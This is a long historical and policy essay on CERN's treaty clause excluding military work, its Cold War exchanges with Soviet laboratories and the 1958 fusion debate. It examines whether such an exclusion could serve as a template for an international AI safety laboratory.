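# CERN's exclusion of military work and its East–West physics exchange as a template for AI

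## CERN, Dubna and the argument from analogy

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory in Geneva. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 under a treaty, the CERN Convention, that bars it from work for military requirements. A founding rule of this kind is called a *military exclusion*. Through most of the Cold War, CERN also exchanged physicists and equipment with laboratories in the Soviet Union. In recent years, some researchers, company heads and policy writers have proposed a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded artificial intelligence laboratory run jointly by many countries. Some of them want it to do safety research that even rival states could share. Whether CERN's history supports that hope depends on how the exclusion and the exchange were connected, and on how closely AI research resembles particle physics.

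### Three laboratories in two blocs

Particle physicists work with accelerators. An accelerator drives charged particles, such as protons or electrons, to nearly the speed of light and then into a fixed target or into a second beam coming the other way. Radiofrequency cavities give the particles their pushes, and magnets focus the beam and bend its path. In the collision some of the energy turns into new particles, many of which decay almost at once. Detectors record what they decay into, and from those traces physicists work out what matter consists of. This is *fundamental research*: its aim is to understand nature, with no application in view. The energies are enormous for a particle and tiny for anything else. A proton in the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's ring of 27 kilometres, carries roughly the energy of a safety pin dropped from a height of two centimetres, a comparison from CERN's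 *What is an accelerator?*

The machines of the 1950s and 1960s reached energies of tens of gigaelectronvolts (GeV), or tens of billions of electronvolts. Reaching higher energies in a ring required stronger magnets or a bigger ring, and both were expensive, so very few laboratories had a machine near the record at any given time. Physicists elsewhere wanted time on those machines.

Expense is also a large reason CERN exists. No European state could rival the United States or the Soviet Union alone after the war, and the founders wanted both scientific recovery and independence, a motive that Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* stresses in drawing lessons for AI. The American physicist Isidor Rabi raised the idea of a joint laboratory at a UNESCO meeting in 1950. Delegates of nine of the twelve founding states signed the convention in Paris on 1 July 1953, and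 the other three said they would sign shortly, according to an account in CERN's archives. The twelve were Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. The organisation came into being on 29 September 1954, once France and West Germany had ratified, as CERN's *The European Organization for Nuclear Research is born* records.

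Europe then lay between two armed camps, led by the United States and the Soviet Union, both of which had nuclear weapons. From 1955, nine of CERN's twelve founders belonged to NATO. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral, and Yugoslavia was a socialist state that had broken with Moscow. Western governments restricted exports of sensitive goods to the Eastern bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris. European states had to accept its controls in return for American reconstruction aid. Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, warn against treating either camp as united, and much of the accelerators' history supports this. France, for example, dealt independently with Soviet physicists from the start.

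Not everybody in the 1950s saw CERN as neutral. The French communist press attacked it in 1953 as a way to put European talent at the service of the United States. Soviet officials thought much the same. In November 1955 Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the Soviet ministry responsible for atomic weapons, told the Communist Party's Central Committee that the American government had orchestrated CERN's creation. He proposed a separate institute for the socialist countries, which could then deal with CERN as an institution in its own right and exchange data and staff with it.

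The result was the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, near Moscow. Eleven socialist states founded it on 26 March 1956: Albania, Bulgaria, China, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia, North Korea, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union. According to JINR's *History*, its main task was to be peaceful research in nuclear and high-energy physics, though the Soviet state provided the site, which included facilities that had until then been secret and military. JINR's larger accelerator started up in April 1957 and held the world energy record, 10 GeV, until CERN's Proton Synchrotron overtook it less than three years later. The membership split along with the socialist bloc, as Albania withdrew in 1961 and China in 1965.

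The Institute for High Energy Physics at Protvino, which physicists usually call Serpukhov after the nearby town, is often confused with Dubna. It dates from November 1963 and was a Soviet national laboratory, with no other member states, that answered to the state committee for atomic energy. According to CERN Courier's *Golden jubilee in Protvino* (2013), its accelerator reached a world-record 76 GeV on the night of 14 October 1967, and early the next year teams from CERN and France's atomic energy commission were among the first to do experiments there.

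CERN thus had two kinds of Soviet partner, one international and one national. It worked with each through *exchange agreements*, written arrangements between laboratories to swap staff, equipment, data or accelerator time. The first three physicists from JINR arrived in Geneva in the summer of 1960 for a six-month stay. CERN's agreement with Serpukhov followed on 4 July 1967. CERN Courier's *CERN-JINR reciprocal observers* (2015) reports that exchanges between Geneva and Dubna continued throughout the Cold War.

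### Dual use, frontier models and safety research

Knowledge, equipment or skills have a *dual use* when they serve both civilian and military ends. A physicist can use a laser to align or calibrate an apparatus, for example, and an army can use one to find the range of a target. Hof and colleagues report that when CERN prepared its equipment for Serpukhov, the United States blocked the export of a laser, and the Soviet staff had to find a replacement. Fundamental research can therefore depend on dual-use equipment even when its findings have no apparent military use.

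In AI, a *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. The systems that first solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, in 2025, were frontier models then, but a system stops being one as better ones appear. Definitions differ in scope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different kinds of task. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses a wider definition that also includes specialised models and the agents and robots that developers build on top of models, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power.

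The same document has some bearing on military exclusion. Its two leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, and its contributors come largely from Chinese institutions, with some from Western ones. They left military applications out of its scope while granting that these are an important part of AI safety governance. In that sense, a mixed Chinese and Western group has already agreed to set military work aside, but only for a written assessment, which did not require anyone to hand over a model, a tool or a trained engineer.

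*AI safety research* is technical work meant to make AI systems do what people intend, resist misuse and be open to checking. One branch is interpretability, in which researchers look inside a model to find out why it produced a particular output, for example why it refused one request and granted a nearly identical one. Another is *dangerous-capability evaluation*, which means testing whether a model can do something harmful, such as carry out a cyber attack or help with a biological weapon. A *weapons-relevant capability* is a harmful ability that would materially help somebody build or use weapons, including cyber weapons.

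### The argument in four premises

Many people who cite CERN when discussing AI have its scale or spirit in mind, and Chatham House describes one increasingly prominent proposal in those terms. Others take more from the comparison. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage defines a CERN for AI as shared infrastructure that a global scientific community would build and run openly, "for civilian rather than military purposes", and he puts joint safety work ahead of joint work on more capable systems. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has called for "a CERN for AGI for international coordination on safety research", as quoted in *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay against the idea. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks.) At Davos in January 2026, he said that he had always dreamed of a scientific collaboration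 as AGI came near, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

An essay in Lawfare treats the race between the United States and China for AI supremacy as misguided, because the side that comes second could face annihilation in a war. On that view, rivals have a self-interested reason to pool some of the work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which Americans and Soviets worked together on methods of nuclear verification. This precedent is awkward for anyone who uses CERN as a template, because CERN excludes military work and the experiment dealt with the weapons themselves.

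Together, these strands form an argument with four premises. The argument is reconstructed from what advocates write, but they do not divide it into these steps themselves.

1. CERN's military exclusion kept its work apart from weapons.
2. That separation let physicists of rival blocs work together.
3. AI safety research can be separated from weapons in the same way.
4. States and companies would join a laboratory on those terms.

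If all four are true, an international laboratory with a military exclusion could do AI safety research that rival states share. The argument does not apply to every plan named after CERN. CFG's *CERN for AI*, for instance, is a proposal for European strategic autonomy, and a laboratory with that purpose does not need Chinese or American partners. The argument also leaves open how much CERN depended on the unique historical conditions of its founding, which Frazier examines in *Prioritizing International AI Research*.

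Each premise could be false while the other three were true, and it matters which, because a different remedy would follow in each case.

CERN's work may have stayed separate from weapons without the exclusion being the cause. Fermilab, the American accelerator laboratory that dates from 1967, was outside CERN's convention, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which also oversaw American nuclear weapons, funded it. Yet its research was unclassified, and it too set up exchanges with Soviet laboratories. If the subject matter kept particle physicists away from weapons at both places, then a government that copied CERN's clause into a treaty on AI would be copying a rule that had no effect on that separation.

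The French case raises a different doubt about the link between separation from military work and cooperation. France's atomic energy commission had built the French bomb, first tested in 1960, yet it signed its own agreement for research at Serpukhov on 11 October 1966, nearly nine months before CERN did, going by the dates in CERN Courier. President de Gaulle wanted closer ties with Moscow, and the Soviets wanted Western instruments. Perhaps those interests would have led to an agreement with CERN even if it had not excluded military work. A defender of the premise can reply that the French did only particle physics at Serpukhov, so the work was separate even if the institution was not. That reply has some force, but it makes the kind of research matter more than CERN's founding rule.

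Even if advocates have the history right and governments are willing, AI safety research might not be *separable*, that is, its results, tools or staff might give real help to weapons programmes. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, evaluators have to build a realistic network, get the model to produce the best attack it can and record which methods succeed. All of this would be useful to a military cyber unit. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that in cybersecurity and biosecurity, the AI capabilities that help defenders may also speed up attacks.

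Lastly, members might stay away even if the research were harmless to share. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that even Mistral, a French developer well behind the leaders, would resist being absorbed into a joint frontier project. Brundage, who favours such a project, concedes that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. A government could also accept that interpretability research is safe to publish and still prefer to keep its few good interpretability researchers working on its own military systems.

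## What CERN's convention excludes

Article II.1 of CERN's 1953 treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (London: Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1960), excludes military work in half a sentence. Under the paragraph's first sentence, European states are to work together through CERN on nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and on other research "essentially related" to it. Under the second, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. In 1971 the member states rewrote much of Article II to make room for a second laboratory with a far larger accelerator, but this paragraph is unchanged in the amended text on CERN's website.

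### Subject, purpose and publication

The paragraph contains a limit on subject, the military exclusion and a duty to publish. In 1953 "nuclear research" could have meant reactors or bombs as easily as particles, so the rest of Article II narrows it to a list that would have ruled out a bomb project even without the military exclusion. CERN was to have two accelerators, a proton synchrotron above 10 billion electronvolts and a smaller machine of about 600 million, with the apparatus and buildings they required. It could also organise cooperation in theory, cosmic rays and training. Anything further needed the approval of two-thirds of all member states.

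The convention does not explain why it excludes military work as well as limiting CERN's subject, but the subject limit alone would allow some military work. Research "essentially related" to particle physics includes work on magnets, vacuum systems, fast electronics and radiation detectors, some of which armies also want. If a CERN engineer improved a detector for an experiment and a defence ministry then asked for a version to suit its own needs, the engineering would barely change, but the work would now be for a military requirement. On this reading, the exclusion depends on the need the work is meant to meet, not on how the finished device could be used. The convention does not define "military requirements", so other readings are possible. A much wider one would be impractical, because a ban on everything an army could use would have stopped CERN from building detectors.

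The duty to publish indirectly supports the exclusion of military work. A ministry that pays for research usually wants the results before its enemies have them, so it has little reason to fund work at CERN that its enemies could read on the same day. Publication also makes a breach easier to notice. Physicists at the few laboratories with large accelerators knew roughly what the others were doing, and a group at CERN that worked on a detector for two years and published nothing would have had to answer questions from colleagues from eleven other countries. Neither effect is a guarantee, because the duty covers results. A team could publish its physics while a sponsor quietly took the drawings and the workshop experience.

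The members oversee CERN through a Council of up to two delegates from each state, which approves the research and the budget and publishes an annual report and audited accounts. The convention does not provide for inspectors. Disputes about the convention's meaning that the Council cannot settle go to the International Court of Justice, unless the members involved agree on another way to settle them. The Council can expel, by a two-thirds vote, a member that fails to meet its obligations. But Article II.1 binds the organisation, not its members, so expulsion is a poor remedy for a breach of it. A state outside CERN, such as the Soviet Union, had no seat on the Council and no access to the disputes procedure. It had to judge CERN by CERN's publications and by what its own visiting physicists saw.

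The exclusion is very hard to remove, however, because any member state can block an amendment to the convention by withholding its written acceptance.

### What members, staff and partners may do

Britain tested its first atomic bomb nine months before it signed the convention, and France later built one too. CERN membership did not require either country to give up its weapons work. Once CERN has published a result, a weapons laboratory in a member state can use it as freely as a university can. The convention also requires less openness of members than of CERN itself. Article III.4 obliges members to help with the exchange of people and technical information, but lets them withhold whatever they think would harm their security.

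The rules for staff apply only while they are in post. Article VI.4 makes their responsibilities "exclusively international in character" and forbids them to take instructions from any government in their duties. A physicist could come to CERN from a weapons programme and go back to it afterwards. Several of the founders had close ties to national atomic programmes. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) lists the committee that picked the first senior staff, which included John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research establishment at Harwell, Francis Perrin of France's atomic energy commission, and Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project. When CERN did look into a candidate's past, its concern was political. *The "Problem of Evil" and Postwar Scientific Cooperation in Europe*, by the historian John Krige, reports that Felix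 Bloch, the first Director-General, found it extremely difficult to support a German as head of administration and finance unless he could be sure that the man had no compromising political past.

The convention also places no restrictions on what other work CERN's partners do. CERN must cooperate as fully as possible with laboratories in its member states, and it may work with other institutions if two-thirds of the Council agree. Restricting partners' other work would have been awkward with the French atomic energy commission, and more so with Serpukhov, which had ties to the Soviet atomic authorities.

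### Other ways to keep work peaceful

CERN's clause restricts the work that CERN does, whereas JINR's restricts what anybody later does with its findings. Under Article 4 of the *Charter of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (1999), results obtained at the institute "can be used only for peaceful purposes". The same sentence is in the 1992 charter, which replaced the one from 1956. Taken literally, JINR's rule is stricter, because a missile designer who used a measurement published by JINR would violate it but could use one from CERN without violating CERN's clause. But the charter also provides for JINR to publish papers and to pass applied results to industry to help pay for its research, and it is hard to see how anyone could trace a finding after that. The charter's chapter on membership provides for expulsion only over unpaid contributions.

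Some critics think the rule has already failed. Hryn'ova (2026), in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, uses research plans, annual reports, local news and a sanctions database to trace JINR's ties to arms makers in Dubna. One is Raduga, a bureau across the Volga that designs cruise missiles. In the early 1990s the managers of JINR and Raduga joined a single board of the town's main employers, and she describes the two organisations cooperating on training and infrastructure since then. Ukraine placed JINR under sanctions on 8 August 2025. Hryn'ova also claims that this cooperation made Russia's recent improvements in missiles and bombs possible, but a shared board and training programmes are weak evidence for that. Even if she is right about the training, JINR may have kept to the letter of its charter, because a trained engineer is not a research result.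 CERN's clause has the same gap, since it does not limit where people work after they leave.

The Antarctic Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other states signed in 1959, adds inspection. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests there, but states may still use military personnel and equipment for research. To prevent abuse, each state that takes part in the treaty's decisions can appoint observers, who may enter any station at any time. Inspection suits this ban because observers can see a base or a weapons test, whereas at CERN they would have had to work out what an experiment was for.

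The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, tracks nuclear material. Under its safeguards, a state declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the declaration against their own measurements. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. The aim is to detect early whether a state has diverted enough material for a bomb. The safeguards still allow some military use, since states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty may arrange with the agency to withdraw material for a submarine reactor. They also depend on having physical material to measure. CERN produces mainly findings and trained people, and there is no comparable way to account for either.

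### How the clause came about

Lew Kowarski advised the French diplomat François de Rose in the first talks about a joint laboratory and later headed one of CERN's planning groups. In his account, physicists needed a shared machine and statesmen wanted visible proof of European unity. Physicists had learned to work with diplomats while serving as experts for the United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the two groups began to explore the idea of a joint laboratory in private. In December 1949 Raoul Dautry, the administrator of France's atomic energy commission, brought the idea to a cultural conference in Lausanne, which adopted a resolution stressing the peaceful aspects of nuclear science.

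Kowarski takes that wording as the first sign of a dilemma. Governments were ready to fund atomic energy, but it also brought secrecy and separate national programmes. The solution was to choose a field that avoided "the taboos on uranium fission" but was close enough to it for joint successes to benefit the national programmes. High-energy physics, the "close but distinct neighbour" of fission, fitted best. The founders therefore hoped that the laboratory would help national atomic work, although Kowarski does not specify which parts.

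In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, a member of the American delegation, got UNESCO's General Conference in Florence to pass resolution 2.21. It authorised UNESCO's director-general to help set up regional research centres in fields where no one country's effort was sufficient. The resolution does not mention accelerators, military work or Europe. According to an article by Krige in Physics Today (2004), it mattered so much to European physicists because Rabi had authorisation from the State Department, which they took as a sign that the United States would not block a physics laboratory in Western Europe. Washington had become more willing to share nuclear information with its allies after the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949.

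Krige argues that the Americans also expected to gain. In 1952 Alan Waterman, the director of the National Science Foundation, told a federal commission that the United States had developed radar, the atomic bomb and jet aircraft from discoveries made abroad. President Truman had recently backed the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists on war work, so it suited the United States for Europeans to continue basic research. In a State Department report of May 1950, a panel that included Rabi also valued scientific exchange as a discreet way to gauge the abilities of physicists in the Soviet Union and elsewhere. None of this would have breached Article II.1, so CERN could refuse all military work and still be useful to one side in the Cold War.

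Germany was a further concern. Allied Control Law 25, of April 1946, banned German research in eight fields of military significance, including applied nuclear physics and reactor construction, but allowed some peaceful basic science. German physicists could not restart their only cyclotron, a small accelerator at Heidelberg, until 1947. In August 1948 the American military government refused a request from Göttingen to have Siemens build another small accelerator. Yet in Florence Rabi named West Germany as a possible member of the new laboratory. According to Physics Today, German physics could recover there inside an intergovernmental body that would restrict it to non-military research. Krige adds in his later essay that Rabi left out a reactor partly because the occupation laws would have kept Germans away from it. If he is right, the founders could use a non-military laboratory to restrain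 one of their own members, a purpose unrelated to the Soviet bloc.

The two accounts differ on who set the terms. Kowarski says European physicists had settled on high-energy physics by June 1950, and that Rabi was the first to express American sympathy publicly. He does not mention Law 25 in connection with that choice. Krige gives Rabi and American foreign policy a much larger part, and reports that many Europeans at first thought Rabi's proposal included a reactor. Neither account is ideal evidence. Kowarski was writing a CERN report about an organisation he had helped to found, and Krige's evidence for some of Rabi's motives comes from interviews in 1973 and 1983, the first of which Kowarski conducted. But the explanations are compatible, because fear of secrecy and distrust of Germany both favoured high-energy physics.

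Neither author says who proposed the military exclusion, but the documents Kowarski reprints narrow down the date. In February 1952 eleven states agreed to set up a provisional council to plan the laboratory. Their agreement mentions "the progress of fundamental science" but not military work. The exclusion appears in the convention of July 1953. The council discussed drafts in January and March of that year, after it had chosen the field, the two machines and the site. This order suggests that the choice of field separated CERN from weapons work and that the clause confirmed a decision already taken.

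The exclusion may also have been meant to reassure people in Geneva. Opposition to CERN had appeared in local politics at about the time of the signing, and its supporters had to campaign before more than 70% of voters approved the invitation in a referendum. A promise to do no military work would have helped, though Kowarski does not make the connection. The drafters are less likely to have had exchanges with the Soviet bloc in mind. UNESCO had invited all its European members to the founding conference in December 1951, and those in Eastern Europe had not replied.

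### Licences, open source and AI

CERN now applies the exclusion to its dealings with industry. The seventh of ten general principles in its *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) reads in full: "No knowledge transfer for military applications." It covers technology that CERN deliberately passes on under a written agreement, whether through a licence, consultancy or joint development. For example, a maker of medical scanners can license a CERN detector, but the contract will forbid military use. The policy's definitions do not include "military application", so CERN's staff must judge hard cases, such as a company that wants to sell the same chip to hospitals and air forces.

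CERN's duty to publish hinders its exclusion of military work. Its *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* states that a "mere publication" cannot prohibit military use of a technology, but a contract can. CERN therefore asks its staff to report promising inventions to its knowledge transfer experts before making them public. In 2016 staff reported 91 new technologies. The inventor learns within four weeks whether CERN will seek a patent. If CERN obtains one, companies in the countries it covers need a licence, to which CERN can attach its conditions. The policy still puts spreading a technology ahead of earning money from it.

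CERN gives up this control when it releases something openly. Its 2020 *Policy on Software Dissemination* defines open source by the principles of the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition, and these do not let a licence exclude any field of use, including military use. An arms manufacturer that could not get a licence for a patented CERN detector may therefore download CERN's open-source software and use it in a weapon. CERN also wrote an open licence for hardware designs, on the principle that anyone should be able to study, modify and share them.

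The exclusion now extends to AI. CERN set up a steering committee in April 2025 to write an AI strategy, and issued nine general principles after the strategy was approved. According to CERN's page on the principles, the ninth requires any use of AI at CERN to be for non-military purposes only. It applies to CERN, its personnel and anyone who uses its computing facilities, and "use" covers developing and deploying AI as well as using bought-in software and cloud services. The test is again the purpose of the work. A physicist at CERN can analyse collisions with a commercial model whose developer also sells to a defence ministry, so long as the analysis is not for military ends.

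CERN's principle against military work does not cover what outsiders do with AI that CERN releases. The strategy for 2026–2030 refers to CERN's reputation as a "neutral scientific organisation" and favours releasing software and datasets as open source, while protecting critical assets and data. If CERN trained a model to pick out rare signals in noisy data and released it as open source, an army could adapt it to radar or sonar on its own computers without breaking any of the nine principles.

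## Why particle physics could be kept apart from weapons work

The founders' choice of high-energy physics did more to keep CERN away from weapons than the clause against military work. Los Alamos has no such clause and has designed nuclear weapons since 1943, yet in the early 1970s it opened a large accelerator for research on mesons, short-lived particles that CERN's first machines also produced. In 1974, the accelerator's first full year, 331 scientists from 72 institutions had experiments there, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. A weapons laboratory is unlikely to have let in so many outsiders if their research had touched on its secrets.

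Separation can also fail because weapons designers want a field's equipment or the people it has trained, even if they have no use for its results.

### An accelerator without a reactor

Rabi modelled his 1950 proposal on Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, a joint venture of nine East Coast universities. Brookhaven would soon have a 3 GeV accelerator, the Cosmotron, and a 10-megawatt research reactor, which started up two months after he spoke. This helps explain why Europeans initially believed his plan included a reactor, but Rabi firmly opposed one. According to Physics Today, he wanted to copy Brookhaven's organisation, in which rival institutions shared equipment that none could afford alone, but not its range of machines.

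In a reactor, uranium nuclei split and release neutrons, some of which split more nuclei and keep the reaction going. Others are absorbed by uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of natural uranium and turns into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. A graphite reactor that runs on natural uranium makes roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. At full power, a reactor the size of Brookhaven's could make about 3.5 kilograms a year, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six. The members of a joint laboratory with such a reactor would have had to agree on who supplied the uranium, who kept the plutonium and who could use the engineers' experience to build power stations or submarines.

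Rabi expected a reactor to divide the members. Each government would put its own nuclear programme first, and any that had privileged dealings with the United States in atomic physics would want to protect them. An accelerator avoided both problems because it would help European physics recover without directly adding to any member's industrial or military strength. Hindsight may have made this reasoning clearer in his later interviews, but eight years after his proposal, CERN's members quarrelled over nuclear fusion for much the same reasons.

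### Energies, currents and short-lived particles

Splitting a uranium-235 nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts (MeV). In a hydrogen bomb, each fusion of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases 17.6 MeV, about 14 MeV of it carried by a neutron. CERN's proton synchrotron, which entered service in 1960, accelerated each proton to 28,000 MeV (28 GeV), which is 140 times the energy released by a fission and 2,000 times the energy of the fusion neutron.

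A nuclear bomb is powerful because so many nuclei split. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. If all of them split, they release about 8 × 10¹³ joules, the energy of 20,000 tonnes of TNT. A proton at 28 GeV carries 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ joules. An accelerator that delivered a hundred billion such protons every three seconds would need more than 17,000 years to deliver the same energy as the kilogram of uranium.

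The nuclear data a bomb designer needs describe how neutrons behave at energies up to about 14 MeV, in particular how often they split a nucleus, bounce off it or are absorbed by it. Small accelerators are good for measuring this. The Manhattan Project shipped several to Los Alamos in 1943 for the purpose, and as late as 2001 Los Alamos and Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, produced new measurements of a reaction in which a neutron knocks two neutrons out of a plutonium nucleus. At 28 GeV, a proton hits the individual protons and neutrons inside a nucleus and creates new particles, which reveals very little about how the whole nucleus responds to a neutron at the much lower energies relevant to a bomb.

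The new particles are no help to a weapons designer either. A charged pion, the lightest kind of meson, lasts on average 26 billionths of a second. That is longer than the roughly ten billionths of a second between generations of fissions in a bomb, but far too short for anyone to store pions. They would have to come from an accelerator, because creating one takes about 140 MeV in a single collision and the neutrons in a bomb have at most a tenth of that. A fission releases more than 140 MeV, but most of it goes into driving two heavy fragments apart. Pions also could not sustain a chain reaction as neutrons do, because a fission releases two or three new neutrons but no new pions.

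Despite the factor of 2,000, a high-energy machine can still help to make a bomb. A 28 GeV proton that hits a thick block of lead or uranium loses its energy in a cascade of collisions and knocks out several hundred neutrons. Most of these are slow enough to turn uranium-238 into plutonium. The current of CERN's machine was too small to make a useful amount of plutonium. At a hundred billion protons every three seconds, the machine would have taken about a thousand years to produce one gram of neutrons.

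### Accelerators for weapons programmes

Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, wanted to build an accelerator with a far larger current to make material for nuclear weapons. According to Berkeley Lab's history, he considered how to make neutrons by the gram without a reactor after the first Soviet bomb test. A gram of neutrons yields 239 grams of plutonium if uranium-238 absorbs all of it. In October 1949 Lawrence described the idea to members of Congress visiting Berkeley. A huge linear accelerator would bombard a heavy metal, freeing neutrons that would turn lithium into tritium, thorium into uranium-233, or depleted uranium into plutonium.

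The project was named the Materials Testing Accelerator to hide its purpose. According to Berkeley Lab, the final design, from 1951, called for a half-ampere beam of deuterons (deuterium nuclei) at 350 MeV. Each deuteron would have had an eightieth of the energy of a proton at CERN, but the current would have been nearly a hundred million times larger. Even if each deuteron had freed only one neutron, the machine would have produced a gram of neutrons in a little over two days. A subsidiary of Standard Oil built a pilot version at Livermore. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the project ended in 1954, after prospectors had found large uranium deposits in the United States. There was now plenty of uranium for reactors, which could make plutonium more cheaply.

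The Materials Testing Accelerator, a weapons project, relied on the same people and techniques as open physics. The University of California Radiation Laboratory's *Summary of Meeting on Materials Testing Accelerator* (1950) lists Edwin McMillan and Wolfgang Panofsky among those present. Kowarski credits McMillan and two other physicists with the principles of the synchro-cyclotron, the type of machine that CERN built first. Panofsky later founded Stanford's linear accelerator centre. The weapons project also influenced open research. *The Livermore MTA Project and Its Influence on Modern Linacs*, by Philip Livdahl, who worked at Fermilab, a laboratory that does no weapons research, examines how Lawrence's machines influenced later linear accelerators.

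In theory, a beam of fast particles can also be used as a weapon, fired at a missile to wreck its electronics. But a pulse of a hundred billion protons from CERN's synchrotron, a ring more than 600 metres around, carried only about 450 joules, roughly the energy of a pistol bullet. Charged beams also spread out, because like charges repel, and the Earth's magnetic field bends them. No army is known to have put such a weapon into service, but armies did want the techniques for producing and steering intense beams. According to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008), André Gsponer, a young physicist at CERN, discovered in 1978 that accelerator technology of the kind developed there was relevant to classified research on beam weapons.

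Accelerators have been more useful to weapons designers for taking X-ray images. An intense electron beam striking a metal target produces a flash of X-rays bright enough to show what is inside an imploding metal shell. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built such a machine in 1982 and says its scientists used it in the 1990s to record the first detailed digital image of a highly compressed gas cavity inside a weapon. This work requires no knowledge of mesons, but it depends on engineering that particle physicists also use, so CERN's separation from weapons was always weaker for equipment than for results.

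### The fusion study group of 1958

CERN came closest to a subject with military roots when it considered research on controlled fusion, which aims to generate power from the reaction used in a hydrogen bomb. The fuel has to be hotter than a hundred million degrees, at which point it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons, and no solid container can hold it. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had worked on fusion in secret since the early 1950s, chiefly for weapons. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) recounts that they released part of this work for a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958. It emerged that they had duplicated one another's experiments and that none of them was near a working reactor. John Cockcroft had to retract his optimistic claims for ZETA, the main British device. Physicists went back to basic plasma theory, which CERN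 could plausibly take up.

CERN had its own reasons to be interested in plasma physics. The proton synchrotron would be complete within two years, and the engineers building it had begun to look for work elsewhere. Cornelis Bakker, the Director-General, saw plasma physics as a way to keep them. Both kinds of work use magnetic and electric fields to confine and heat charged particles, and some of CERN's accelerator designers were already studying plasmas. Euratom was also a possible source of money. Six European countries, including CERN members, had just founded it as an agency for nuclear power, and its president wanted links with CERN.

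In May 1958 CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, an advisory board of leading physicists, considered a joint study group with Euratom. Werner Heisenberg pointed out that plasma physics would require a new and costly machine. Patrick Blackett, the British member, argued that fusion went beyond CERN's remit of basic research and could cause trouble over patents. Bakker replied that CERN would remain "a completely open institute". Edoardo Amaldi, who chaired both this committee and Euratom's scientific committee, said the study could leave out practical applications, and the members agreed on those terms.

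The governments were harder to persuade. On 20 June, Britain and the other states outside Euratom blocked the plan in CERN's Council, and Bakker had to hold back a press release he had already prepared. A week later the Council adopted a much weaker version on British terms. The group would survey existing work and make non-binding recommendations. It would do no research, and Euratom could only send observers. H. L. Verry, an adviser to the British delegation, said privately that others might see this as sabotage of what the French and Italians wanted. France and Italy were behind in fusion and stood to gain most from a joint effort.

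The CERN Study Group on Fusion Problems met three times in Geneva between September 1958 and March 1959. John Adams, the British engineer in charge of CERN's proton synchrotron, chaired it. Physicists came from the member states with expertise in fusion, and Euratom and the European Nuclear Energy Agency sent observers. Amasa Bishop of the American Atomic Energy Commission, who had earlier led the research division of the secret American fusion programme, also took part. The group's report did not recommend a joint laboratory. In April 1959 CERN's senior managers advised against entering fusion research, a field of commercial and strategic significance, and the following year CERN's leading plasma physicist moved to a Euratom group in Italy. Adams became the first director of Culham, a new British fusion laboratory. The study group continued as an informal club for exchanging reports until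 about 1964.

Hof puts most weight on British interests. Britain had tested a thermonuclear bomb in 1957, and on 3 July 1958, a week after the Council's decision, it signed an agreement with the United States restoring nuclear cooperation. Sharing fusion expertise freely with the rest of Europe might have endangered that position. Rabi had expected a reactor to bring out the same two forces, national advantage and a private relationship with Washington.

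There was also a scientific case against a joint fusion laboratory. Nobody yet knew which device to build, so several national teams with modest machines could reasonably try different designs. Scandinavian physicists also feared that a fusion programme at CERN would drain money from accelerators. When fusion later needed very large equipment, Europeans built it together. The Joint European Torus began operating at Culham in 1983, ten years after Britain had joined the European Community and formalised its part in Euratom. Fusion's link with weapons therefore did not rule out cooperation permanently, but in 1958 no shared machine was valuable enough to outweigh it.

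The military exclusion plays little part in Hof's account of these debates. Blackett appealed to CERN's restriction to fundamental research, others to cost, and the British government mainly to its own interests. The convention did matter, because that restriction gave opponents a respectable argument.

The 1958 declassification also shows how governments themselves divided fusion into safe and dangerous parts. They released work on magnetic confinement, in which magnetic fields hold the plasma in place. Hof lists the pinch, the tokamak, the stellarator and the magnetic mirror as devices of this kind. Unlike a bomb, such a machine typically holds a plasma about a hundred thousand times thinner than air and is meant to keep it hot for as long as possible.

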